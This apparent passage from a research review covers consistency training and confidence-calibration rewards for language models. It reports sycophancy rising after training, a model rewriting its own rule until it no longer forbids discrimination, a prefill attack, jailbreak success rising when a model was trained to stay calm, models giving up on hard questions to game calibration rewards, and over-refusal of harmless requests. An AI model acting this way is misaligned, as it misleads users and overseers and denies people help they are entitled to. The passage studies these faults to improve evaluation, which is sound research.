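- **Self-rewarding:** the model writes one answer and rates it from 0 to 5, and the training text includes both.

Africa and Mani report 602 training runs, but their counts for the four faults add up to 682. The lower total apparently includes only half of the 160 runs that used the two clean-prompt methods. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points. Only the last column includes the largest models.

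| Fault | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training | Label-generation methods | Label-generation runs that reduced the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | 72 of 135 (53%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | 66 of 133 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | 34 of 134 (25%) |

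Sycophancy was the only fault that rose on average in all three columns. The remaining 75% of label-generation runs include any in which sycophancy did not change, and some models may have had little room to get worse.

The large changes from the two clean-prompt methods should be read with caution. In the paper's comparison of methods, models trained with these two scored only 28% and 26% on a four-option exam, where guessing would give 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Reward hacking may therefore have fallen partly because the models could no longer carry out the tricks. Sycophancy may have risen partly because a model that cannot do a sum has no basis for correcting the user.

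Africa and Mani have a different explanation for why they found more sycophancy when Irpan and colleagues had found less. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so the training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In the paper's example of a clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer the model could agree with. The loss of general ability may also have contributed.

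### Does picking the top answer reinforce the fault?

Some label-generation methods have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and that picking from more candidates never weakens the effect. They also prove that selection makes the fault less common if higher-scoring answers are less likely to contain it, and makes no difference if scores and faults are unrelated.

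Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 80% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A randomly chosen answer is then sycophantic 60% of the time. If we instead sample three answers and choose one with the highest score, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the chosen answer is sycophantic 75% of the time. If 60% of the answers at each score were sycophantic, choosing by score would leave the rate at 60%.

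Selecting answers by score explains little of what happened in the experiments. Scores were nearly unrelated to faults. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the share with a fault usually varied by less than ten percentage points. In one model with reward hacking, training on a single answer per question also worked about as well as, or better than, choosing from 2, 4, 8 or 16.

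As a control, Africa and Mani had four of the models write one answer to each question, always choosing the most probable next word, and trained each model on its own answers without any scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, about as much as with some of the consistency methods. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, but it rose by about 4 points with the label-generation methods. Africa and Mani conclude that training a model on its own answers is enough to reduce its less stable faults, but that scoring and selection cause the rise in sycophancy.

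This conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that scores were nearly unrelated to faults. But the control differs from the other methods in more than selection. It always uses the most probable words, while most of the others choose words partly at random. The two methods with the largest average rises in sycophancy don't choose between competing answers. Self-refinement (7.8 points) adds an instruction to improve a draft, and self-rewarding (6.0 points) adds a rating to the training text. Multi-view consistency drops whole questions on which the model's answers disagree, which may leave mostly questions on which its habits are firm.

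Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question would not reveal any of these changes. Both findings can therefore be right if sycophancy rose because the methods changed the training answers as a whole, rather than because they picked the worst of several answers. Africa and Mani think such a shift is probably the main cause of the effects they found, though they do not claim a full causal account.

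The control is also weaker evidence than its average suggests. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of its 20 runs, close to the 25% for the label-generation methods. When Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did, and that difference was barely significant.

### Stable and unstable faults

Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of consistency training depends on how stable a fault is, meaning how reliably it appears in much the same form across different wordings and attempts. If a model cheats in a different way each time, its answers share no single trick for the training to reinforce. But if it responds to every mistaken user with the same praise and agreement, those answers are already consistent.

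To test this, they had an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answer the same questions. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. This result supports the idea only indirectly, because the test compared two models rather than one model's answers to different wordings of the same question. The idea also doesn't clearly predict the result for spurious correlations. Giving a good rating whenever a review mentions "ambiance" looks like a stable habit, yet the label-generation methods had almost no average effect on it.

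In the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently, which would make the fault stable. But there were only ten runs per fault, and they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to measure a fault's stability before training and use it to predict the training's effect.

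The rise in sycophancy also came almost entirely from one model. With the label-generation methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points across five models, but by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to continue text. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had further training to be a helpful assistant.

Most people use instruction-tuned models, so these results don't show that consistency training makes ordinary chatbots more sycophantic. Africa and Mani also created the faults artificially, using about 20 sums to induce sycophancy, and natural faults may behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a model can become more sycophantic while learning from its own answers. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and checking for them again after it.

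### Changing the rule or the behaviour

Copying from clean prompts assumes that the clean answer is the better one. When a model's description of itself conflicts with what it does, either one could be wrong. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to state its rule for a type of request, and separately give it a request of that type. Judges score whether the response follows the rule, and training then makes agreement more likely by changing the rule, the behaviour or both.

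In one example, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B to check university applications for "cultural fit" and to point out minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's traditional values. The model's stated rule forbids content that promotes discrimination, but it offers to help. None of the eight judges rates the response as following the rule.

When training changes the model's behaviour, the model refuses the request. When training changes its rules instead, it still offers to help, but the rule now forbids only things such as instructions for suicide and recipes for illegal explosives. In both cases, all eight judges find the behaviour consistent with the rule, so the agreement score is perfect whether the model stops discriminating or drops its objection to discrimination.

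Pres and colleagues measured the effects on a larger scale. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rules. The prediction gain is 1 if the rules removed all of Gemini's errors and negative if they made its predictions worse. The researchers also counted how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

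| What the training changed | Prediction gain from the rules | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 15% |
| Rules | 0.81 | Slightly fewer |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Changing the rules made the model much more predictable. Training on its behaviour made it much safer, but the model then refused 10% of harmless requests.

Changing the description is the right choice when the aim is to find out what a model does. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins, but told it the actual chance of heads for only half of them. They then rewarded the model for stating chances that matched its own flips on 40 of the other coins. Its stated chances also became much more accurate for the remaining ten. This resembles better reporting, since the training helped the model describe what it had already learned to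 do.

But when a rule is supposed to limit behaviour, rewriting it to allow whatever the model does defeats its purpose. A rule can also match the model's behaviour only because it is vague. In early versions of the method, models often stated the same rule, "be safe", for every situation. Almost any response can fit that rule, so Pres and colleagues asked for more specific rules and used judges with conflicting ethical views, who were likely to disagree about vague ones.

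### When fixing one fault worsens another

Even a well-chosen clean answer can teach a habit that causes harm elsewhere. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, including Africa, 2026) applied consistency training to four more problems. One is a prefill attack, in which someone writes the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Another is the tendency of Google's Gemma models to produce text resembling distress after a user repeatedly rejects their work. The other two are adopting a harmful historical figure's persona and misbehaving when a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

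Bias-augmented consistency training greatly reduced all four problems. The results for the phrase fit Africa and Mani's explanation of why they differ from Irpan and colleagues. The models rarely misbehaved without the phrase, so training them to respond the same way when the phrase was present spread good behaviour.

Gautam and colleagues also tried two new methods that make other parts of a model's internal activity agree. One matches the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other matches the activity of the units that process each token between attention steps. Both methods reduced sycophancy but, like activation consistency training, worsened the signs of distress. Gautam and colleagues argue that matching activity on the prompt does not target these signs well, because they develop over the model's own responses.

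The effects on other problems were mixed. In one Gemma model, training against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. But after the model was trained to stay calm when repeatedly rejected, its average distress score fell from 4.5 to 0.5 out of 10, and the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is useful when a user keeps rejecting its work but harmful when it should refuse a request.

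## What do models learn when they are rewarded for calibration?

Consistency training can reinforce a wrong answer because it never compares the answer with the facts. Calibration methods make that comparison, but some use it only to change the confidence attached to each answer. Others make confidence part of the training reward, which can also make the answers themselves better or worse.

### Adjusting confidence after training

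When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, corrects these probabilities without changing the model. It uses a single number, the temperature *T*, and replaces the probability *pᵢ* of each option with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Developers choose the temperature, *T*, that gives the best score on a set of questions with known answers, then apply it to new questions. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident.

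Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% to four options. With *T* = 2, the formula takes the square root of each and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%. The options stay in the same order, so the model chooses the same answer and gets the same share of questions right. If answers like this one are right 56% of the time, the formula has improved the model's calibration without adding to its knowledge.

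The same temperature applies to every question, much as Stone and Opel's students lowered their confidence on easy and hard slides alike. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, uses 20 numbers for four options and can change which option the model ranks highest. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, fitted it on 200 exam questions and tested it on 800 others. For an unmodified Qwen3-8B, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and results) fell from 0.101 to 0.060, and accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. The extra accuracy may have little to do with the exam subjects, since matrix scaling can correct a bias such as choosing option C too often.

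### The easiest way to a low calibration error

A model can bring its expected calibration error close to zero by always stating its average accuracy. If it gets 630 of 1,000 questions right and states 63% confidence every time, the error is exactly zero. This keeps working only if new questions are about as hard as the old ones, whereas forecasters can pass a calibration test on any sequence of events by randomising their forecasts.

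This is still an improvement for a model that used to claim certainty every time. Its Brier score falls from 0.37 to 0.23, and a user who knows nothing else about the model learns how far to trust it. But the user can't tell which answers to check, because the model gives them all the same confidence. After calibration training, a model therefore has to score better than this before we can conclude that it has learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

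### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

Models often need such a correction because of how developers score them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can learn spelling from many examples but can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the paper's simplified theory predicts that the model will initially get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These confident, plausible errors are called hallucinations.

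Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests score this reply the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it also got slightly fewer questions right.

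The same incentive exists when developers train a model by rewarding correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that stating high confidence carries no penalty.

Exams for people sometimes deduct marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and a blank earns 0, someone with a chance *p* of being right gains *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average by answering. This is positive only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

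Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models the penalty for errors along with each question. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating each penalty as an equivalent reward for declining. The models declined more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question.

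The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The method looked worse under ordinary scoring because it removed some correct answers along with the errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the method raised every model's score.

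### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward itself. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and states a confidence *q*. It then receives

R = a − (q − a)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81. With 10% confidence, a right answer still earns 0.19, while a wrong one loses only 0.01.

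They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from different paragraphs. In a third of the questions they removed one of the two paragraphs the model needed, and in another third they removed both. The table compares models on new questions of this kind. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The second row is a calculation, not an experiment.

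| Training and source of confidence | Correct | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same answers, always 63% | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Same answers, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same answers, second model trained to judge them | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
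| Correctness plus Brier term, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error. But a model could have achieved most of the gain in the Brier score, about 0.14 of 0.16, by stating 63% every time. The higher AUROC is more informative, since a model that always states the same number can't score above 0.50.

Even this gain may not be new knowledge. After ordinary training, the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own answers already separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, at 0.72. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect it. On questions like those in training, the new reward may mainly have taught the model to use this information when stating its confidence.

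Results on six other sets of questions, from trivia to school maths, are better evidence that the model learned something more general. On these questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.60 for the ordinary model's word probabilities and 0.58 for the second model's judgements. Its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues suggest that writing out an analysis of the uncertainty helps, and that a model judging its own answer can use what it worked out while solving the problem. They do not test these explanations separately.

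Calibration carried over to other questions less well than discrimination. The model had become better at identifying its doubtful answers, but its stated confidence no longer matched how often it was right. Its expected calibration error was 0.21 on these questions, compared with 0.03 on the kind it was trained on and 0.46 for the ordinary model. People show a similar weakness when they apply a correction from one quiz to another.

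The training also made the model more consistent, although it was not directly rewarded for consistency. Its confidence varied less when it reached the same answer by different reasoning, and it less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model, which learned from real outcomes, similarly became more consistent.

In a separate experiment on maths, the new reward reduced the expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues got better calibration still by first training the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. But this step substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it had learned. Someone who looked only at calibration would have chosen the version that answered fewer of those questions correctly.

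### When a wrong answer earns more

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a great deal. Suppose developers multiply the Brier term by a weight *k*. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and states confidence *q* can then expect

p − k[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The best confidence to state is still *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). But the model can also give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as nonsense, and state 0% confidence. This earns no reward for correctness but has a perfect Brier score, so the total is 0. The table shows the expected reward in each case.

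| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Brier term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attempt, 10% chance of being right | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Best attempt, 30% chance | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Best attempt, 50% chance | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Best attempt, 90% chance | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Certainly wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *k* = 1, an honest attempt always has a positive expected reward. With *k* = 2, its expected reward is lower than that of nonsense whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the Brier term is the only reward, nonsense has a higher expected reward than even an answer that is 90% likely to be right.

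Training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, and under some rewards these include wrong answers with very low confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. This can happen without any plan to deceive.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. The table shows the share of correct answers on a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen source texts missing from each question.

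| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness plus Brier term, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness plus Brier term, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score, k = 1 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score, k = 0.19 | 63% | 42% | 21% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With *k* = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. This fits the theory that giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. The logarithmic score with a weight of 1 lowered accuracy more, and in theory it makes giving up the better choice when the chance of being right is below 65%. Towards the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

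Each such reply is honest and well calibrated on its own. A user might even prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and Tan and colleagues describe how to build a reward that favours declining to answer when the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold. But developers who use a reward with *k* = 2 to improve a model's reasoning may not realise that they have set such a threshold. The model then stops attempting the problems on which it has most to learn. Overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on easier questions, which would make this change hard to notice.

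The loss of accuracy varied greatly between question sets. With *k* = 2, accuracy barely changed on BigMath, a set of maths problems, even on the hard ones. On another set, DeepMath-103K, it fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, while the model trained only for correctness got between 39% and 53% right.

Average difficulty may explain part of this. If a model can't yet tell which problems it will solve, it can only state its average accuracy. With *k* = 2, doing so gets more reward than giving up only if that average is above 50%. On BigMath, the model trained for correctness got 95% of easy problems and 75% of medium ones right, so continuing to try would have brought more reward than giving up. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the problem occurs.

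### Rewards that favour honest effort

Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards avoid the problem. They write *f*(*c*) for the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) for the reward for a wrong one. A reward that cannot be gamed in this way has three properties:

1. Higher confidence increases the reward for a right answer and reduces the reward for a wrong one.
2. Whatever the chance of being right, the model gets the best expected reward by stating that chance.
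3. The expected reward for an honest answer rises with the chance of being right.

The second property makes the reward a proper scoring rule, and they prove that it implies the first. For smooth functions, it requires that

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c

and that both sides are never positive. Developers can then check the third property by comparing just two numbers. A right answer with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with almost no confidence.

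This is enough because the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly rises at a rate of *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*) as the chance of being right increases. Since *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, the difference is smallest at zero confidence, so it is never negative if it isn't negative there. With the Brier term, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so *k* can be at most 1. Damani and colleagues' reward uses *k* = 1, the largest value allowed.

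Damani and colleagues warned against the logarithmic score because its penalties have no limit, so no correctness reward can always outweigh them. Tan and colleagues limited the penalty by letting the model state only 101 levels of confidence, from about 0.5% to 99.5%. A weight of 0.19 is then small enough to remove the incentive to give up. As the table shows, accuracy stayed as high as with the correctness reward.

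Rewards with these properties are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' exam with penalties. Suppose an examiner secretly draws a threshold *t* and counts an answer only if the model's stated confidence exceeds *t*. A counted answer earns 1 if it is right and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Because the model does not know the threshold, its best strategy is to state its real chance of being right. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds produces a reward that gives no incentive to answer wrongly. If the examiner draws each threshold with probability proportional to 1 − *t*, which favors low thresholds, the average is exactly the reward with *k* = 1.

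Rewards that meet the conditions can still differ in whether they push a model's errors toward overconfidence or underconfidence. The Brier term penalizes both equally. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, stating either 30% or 70% lowers its expected reward by 0.04. Under another reward, which gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, stating 30% lowers expected reward by about 0.03, and stating 70% lowers it by about 0.06. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models.

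That second reward also shows that training can go badly even when the incentives are good. The reward meets all three conditions, yet accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell to 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the correctness reward. The theory describes which behaviour receives the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

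Tan and colleagues tested only three small models, with roughly two to four billion parameters. Their theory assumes that the model gives one answer, which a grader marks either right or wrong. Many real tasks, such as writing a report, allow partial credit, and graders' mistakes can distort the confidence a model learns. There is also no agreed way to handle questions that lack necessary information. A model could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with almost no confidence.

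### Keeping confidence separate from the answer

Developers can avoid the incentive to answer wrongly by keeping the calibration reward from affecting the answers. Damani and colleagues did this with a second model that reads the first model's reasoning and answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The second model can't improve its score by changing the answer. On the HotpotQA questions, it did almost as well as the model trained with the combined reward. However, it did worse on unfamiliar questions, and this approach requires developers to train and run two large models.

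A version that needs less compute replaces the second model with a simple probe of the first model's internal activity. On the HotpotQA questions, it reduced the expected calibration error to 0.10 but reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than giving every answer 63% confidence. The probe hardly helps anyone decide which answers to trust, even though its calibration error is much lower than the ordinary model's.

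Other methods keep one model but change how it learns confidence. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhengzhao Ma and colleagues, who argue for separating reasoning from confidence. Its confidence reward depends on the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. If the reward compared confidence with a single right or wrong result instead, the model would earn more by exaggerating its certainty. If the smoothed measure is close to the model's real chance of success, the model earns the most by stating that chance. But Tan and colleagues note that the method is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not guarantee that accurate confidence earns the most.

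Gaoxiang Luo and colleagues (2026) instead reward a model for ranking its answers well, so that its error rate falls as it withholds its lowest-confidence answers. This targets discrimination, which temperature scaling does little to improve. But good ranking does not ensure that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and Tan and colleagues point out that this method is not a proper scoring rule either. Developers could correct the confidence levels afterwards with temperature scaling.

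### How often do leading models guess?

Many users never see a confidence figure. They see only whether a model answers or says that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this choice, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, released a revised version in October 2026. It defines the hallucination rate as

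wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not answer correctly. Even the model that knows the most answers guesses often. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score (right minus wrong answers) of 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which implies a rate of about 57% (12 divided by the 21 it does not get right).

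Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. It probably has only 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name, far fewer than leading models. On an earlier version of the test, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Small models store fewer facts, so a low rate probably means that they decline most questions.

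A model can lower this rate without learning anything, not even which questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model answers every one of 100 questions and gets half right. The table compares three ways it might start to decline to answer some of them.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
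| Declines 40 questions at random | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% | 0 |
| Declines the 40 it is least sure of | 45 | 15 | 40 | 27% | 30 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Declining questions at random more than halves the hallucination rate, but the remaining answers are no more likely to be right, and the user gets fewer of them. Declining the most doubtful questions is useful because 75% of the remaining answers are right, even though the model has learned no new facts.

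The net score differs between these two cases, but it has a similar weakness when a model is usually wrong. A model that gets 30 questions right and 70 wrong can raise its net score from −40 to 0 by declining every question.

A fall in the rate is more convincing when accuracy does not fall with it. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by four percentage points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Any added caution therefore did not reduce correct answers overall. The 51% is not comparable with Claude Fable 5.2's 57% on the revised test, because the October revision removed questions that had become too easy.

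The rate can even get worse when a model learns something. Of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9. If it learned the answer to one of those 9, it would still make 12 errors, but out of 20 questions without a right answer instead of 21, so the rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's overall ranking of models and the hallucination rate for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With those weights, the extra correct answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate, so knowing more would slightly lower the model's score.

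## How can cosmetic improvement be told from real improvement?

A score can fall when a model learns something and improve when it has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need several tests to find out why a score improved, and each test can miss something.

To see what the tests detect, suppose Nora, Rafael and Clare answer questions about which of two cities has more people, and say how sure they are. Half the questions are easy and half are hard. At first, all three state 95% confidence on the easy questions and get 90% right, and state 75% confidence on the hard ones and get 60% right. They then receive the same feedback on their calibration and on every case where the probabilities they gave a statement and its negation don't add up to 100%.

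Nora studies an atlas, and her accuracy rises until it matches her old confidence. Rafael looks at how often he was right at each level of confidence and starts saying 90% instead of 95% and 60% instead of 75%. Clare says 75% every time because that is her average accuracy. All three now work out their confidence in a statement's negation by subtracting their confidence in the statement from 100%. The table shows their results on new questions.

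| | All three before | Nora (new knowledge) | Rafael (better reporting) | Clare (cosmetic improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy and hard | 90%, 60% | 95%, 75% | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% |
| Confidence, easy and hard | 95%, 75% | 95%, 75% | 90%, 60% | 75%, 75% |
| Contradictions on the negation check | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
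| Brier score | 0.178 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Clashing answers when the cities swap places | 33% | 24% | 33% | 33% |
| Average contradiction over all the swapped questions, in points (0 if the answers agree) | 20 | 14 | 12 | 17 |

All three have perfect scores on the two checks that the feedback covered, so neither check can tell them apart.

### Report accuracy, discrimination and calibration separately

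This test needs no new data. Only Nora's accuracy has risen, from 75% to 85% overall, so new knowledge can't explain the other two's improvement. Clare's AUROC has dropped to 0.50, so her confidence no longer helps distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Splitting the results by difficulty also shows that she is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones, errors that cancel out in the total.

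The split also reveals losses that an average can hide. For example, models stopped attempting hard questions because the calibration reward was too large. Researchers should therefore calculate accuracy over all questions, including those the assessor declined.

The test can mislead if researchers sort the questions by the assessor's own earlier results. Questions the assessor got wrong by bad luck would then count as hard, and the assessor would probably do better on them next time without having learned anything. Researchers can avoid this by using another group's results to decide which questions are hard, as Stone and Opel did. Accuracy can also rise without more knowledge of the subject. For example, a model can gain a point or two by losing a habit of choosing option C too often.

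### Compare with the old answers, rescaled

Rafael's Brier score has improved from 0.178 to 0.165. Researchers can check whether rescaling his probabilities would have achieved the same by using a separate set of questions that he answered before the feedback. On these, he was right 90% of the time when he said 95%, and 60% of the time when he said 75%. The researchers then take the answers he would have given to the new questions without feedback, and change each 95% to 90% and each 75% to 60%. This recalibrated baseline also scores 0.165, so Rafael only ties with it. Nora beats the baseline, so rescaling alone can't explain her score. Clare does worse than the baseline. Feedback that only produces a tie can still be useful, since most users can't do the rescaling themselves.

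Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show why this comparison needs a proper score. They used 10,000 images to estimate an image classifier's accuracy. On 40,000 other images, they used Clare's method, replacing the classifier's confidence with that one figure every time.

| Correction | Correct | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
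|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence every time | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 |

Clare's method had a much lower calibration error than temperature scaling, and it left accuracy unchanged because it kept the classifier's answers. Only the Brier score showed the damage. Part of that damage arose because Chidambaram and Ge completed the forecasts by spreading the remaining probability evenly over all the other labels, which discarded the classifier's second choices. They also list influential papers that reported only accuracy and measures of calibration or overconfidence, though they do not dispute those papers' findings.

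A model could beat a poor baseline without having improved at all. Histogram binning was a poor baseline here. It replaces each probability with the frequency observed for similar probabilities, and it made both accuracy and the Brier score worse.

The baseline should also use all the information in the answers the model gave before training. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model's stated confidence was useless, but the probabilities of its words separated right answers from wrong ones well. A baseline that ignored those probabilities would have made the training seem to teach the model more than it did. Developers who train a model to agree with itself should compare it with a majority vote among the old model's answers, because voting can raise accuracy without any training.

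### Test a kind of consistency that the feedback left out

The feedback covered statements and their negations, so researchers can test consistency on a relation it didn't cover. In this example, they ask each question again on another day with the cities in the opposite order. If someone is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated errors on the two days, their answers conflict on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the questions. At 60% accuracy the rate is 48%, so the average over easy and hard questions is 33%. Nora's rate falls to 24% because she makes fewer mistakes, while Rafael's and Clare's rates don't change.

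An assessor whose improvement is limited to the relations in the feedback has probably learned a narrow trick. ArbitrageForecaster's results fit this pattern, because correcting its forecasts with the negation check made them more contradictory on the conditional check.

The result also depends on how researchers score the contradictions. When two answers clash at 75% confidence, the chances that each city is the larger one add up to 150% or 50%, which is 50 points away from the correct total of 100%. At 60% confidence, the total is only 20 points off. Suppose researchers average this error over all the questions, counting 0 where the two answers agree. The average then falls most for Rafael, from 20 points to 12, although he picks the same cities as before. Nora knows more than he does, but her average falls only to 14. Even Clare improves, to 17. The three are equal on one consistency score,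 but Rafael is ahead of Nora on another.

A held-out check can also be too easy to pass. If the new relation follows from the trained ones, it tests nothing new. A model that assigns 50% to every basic question can pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks by calculating its other answers from those probabilities. A relation is a better test when calculation alone cannot satisfy it, or when the questions are so far apart that a guesser will have forgotten the earlier answer.

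### Hide questions with known answers among the others

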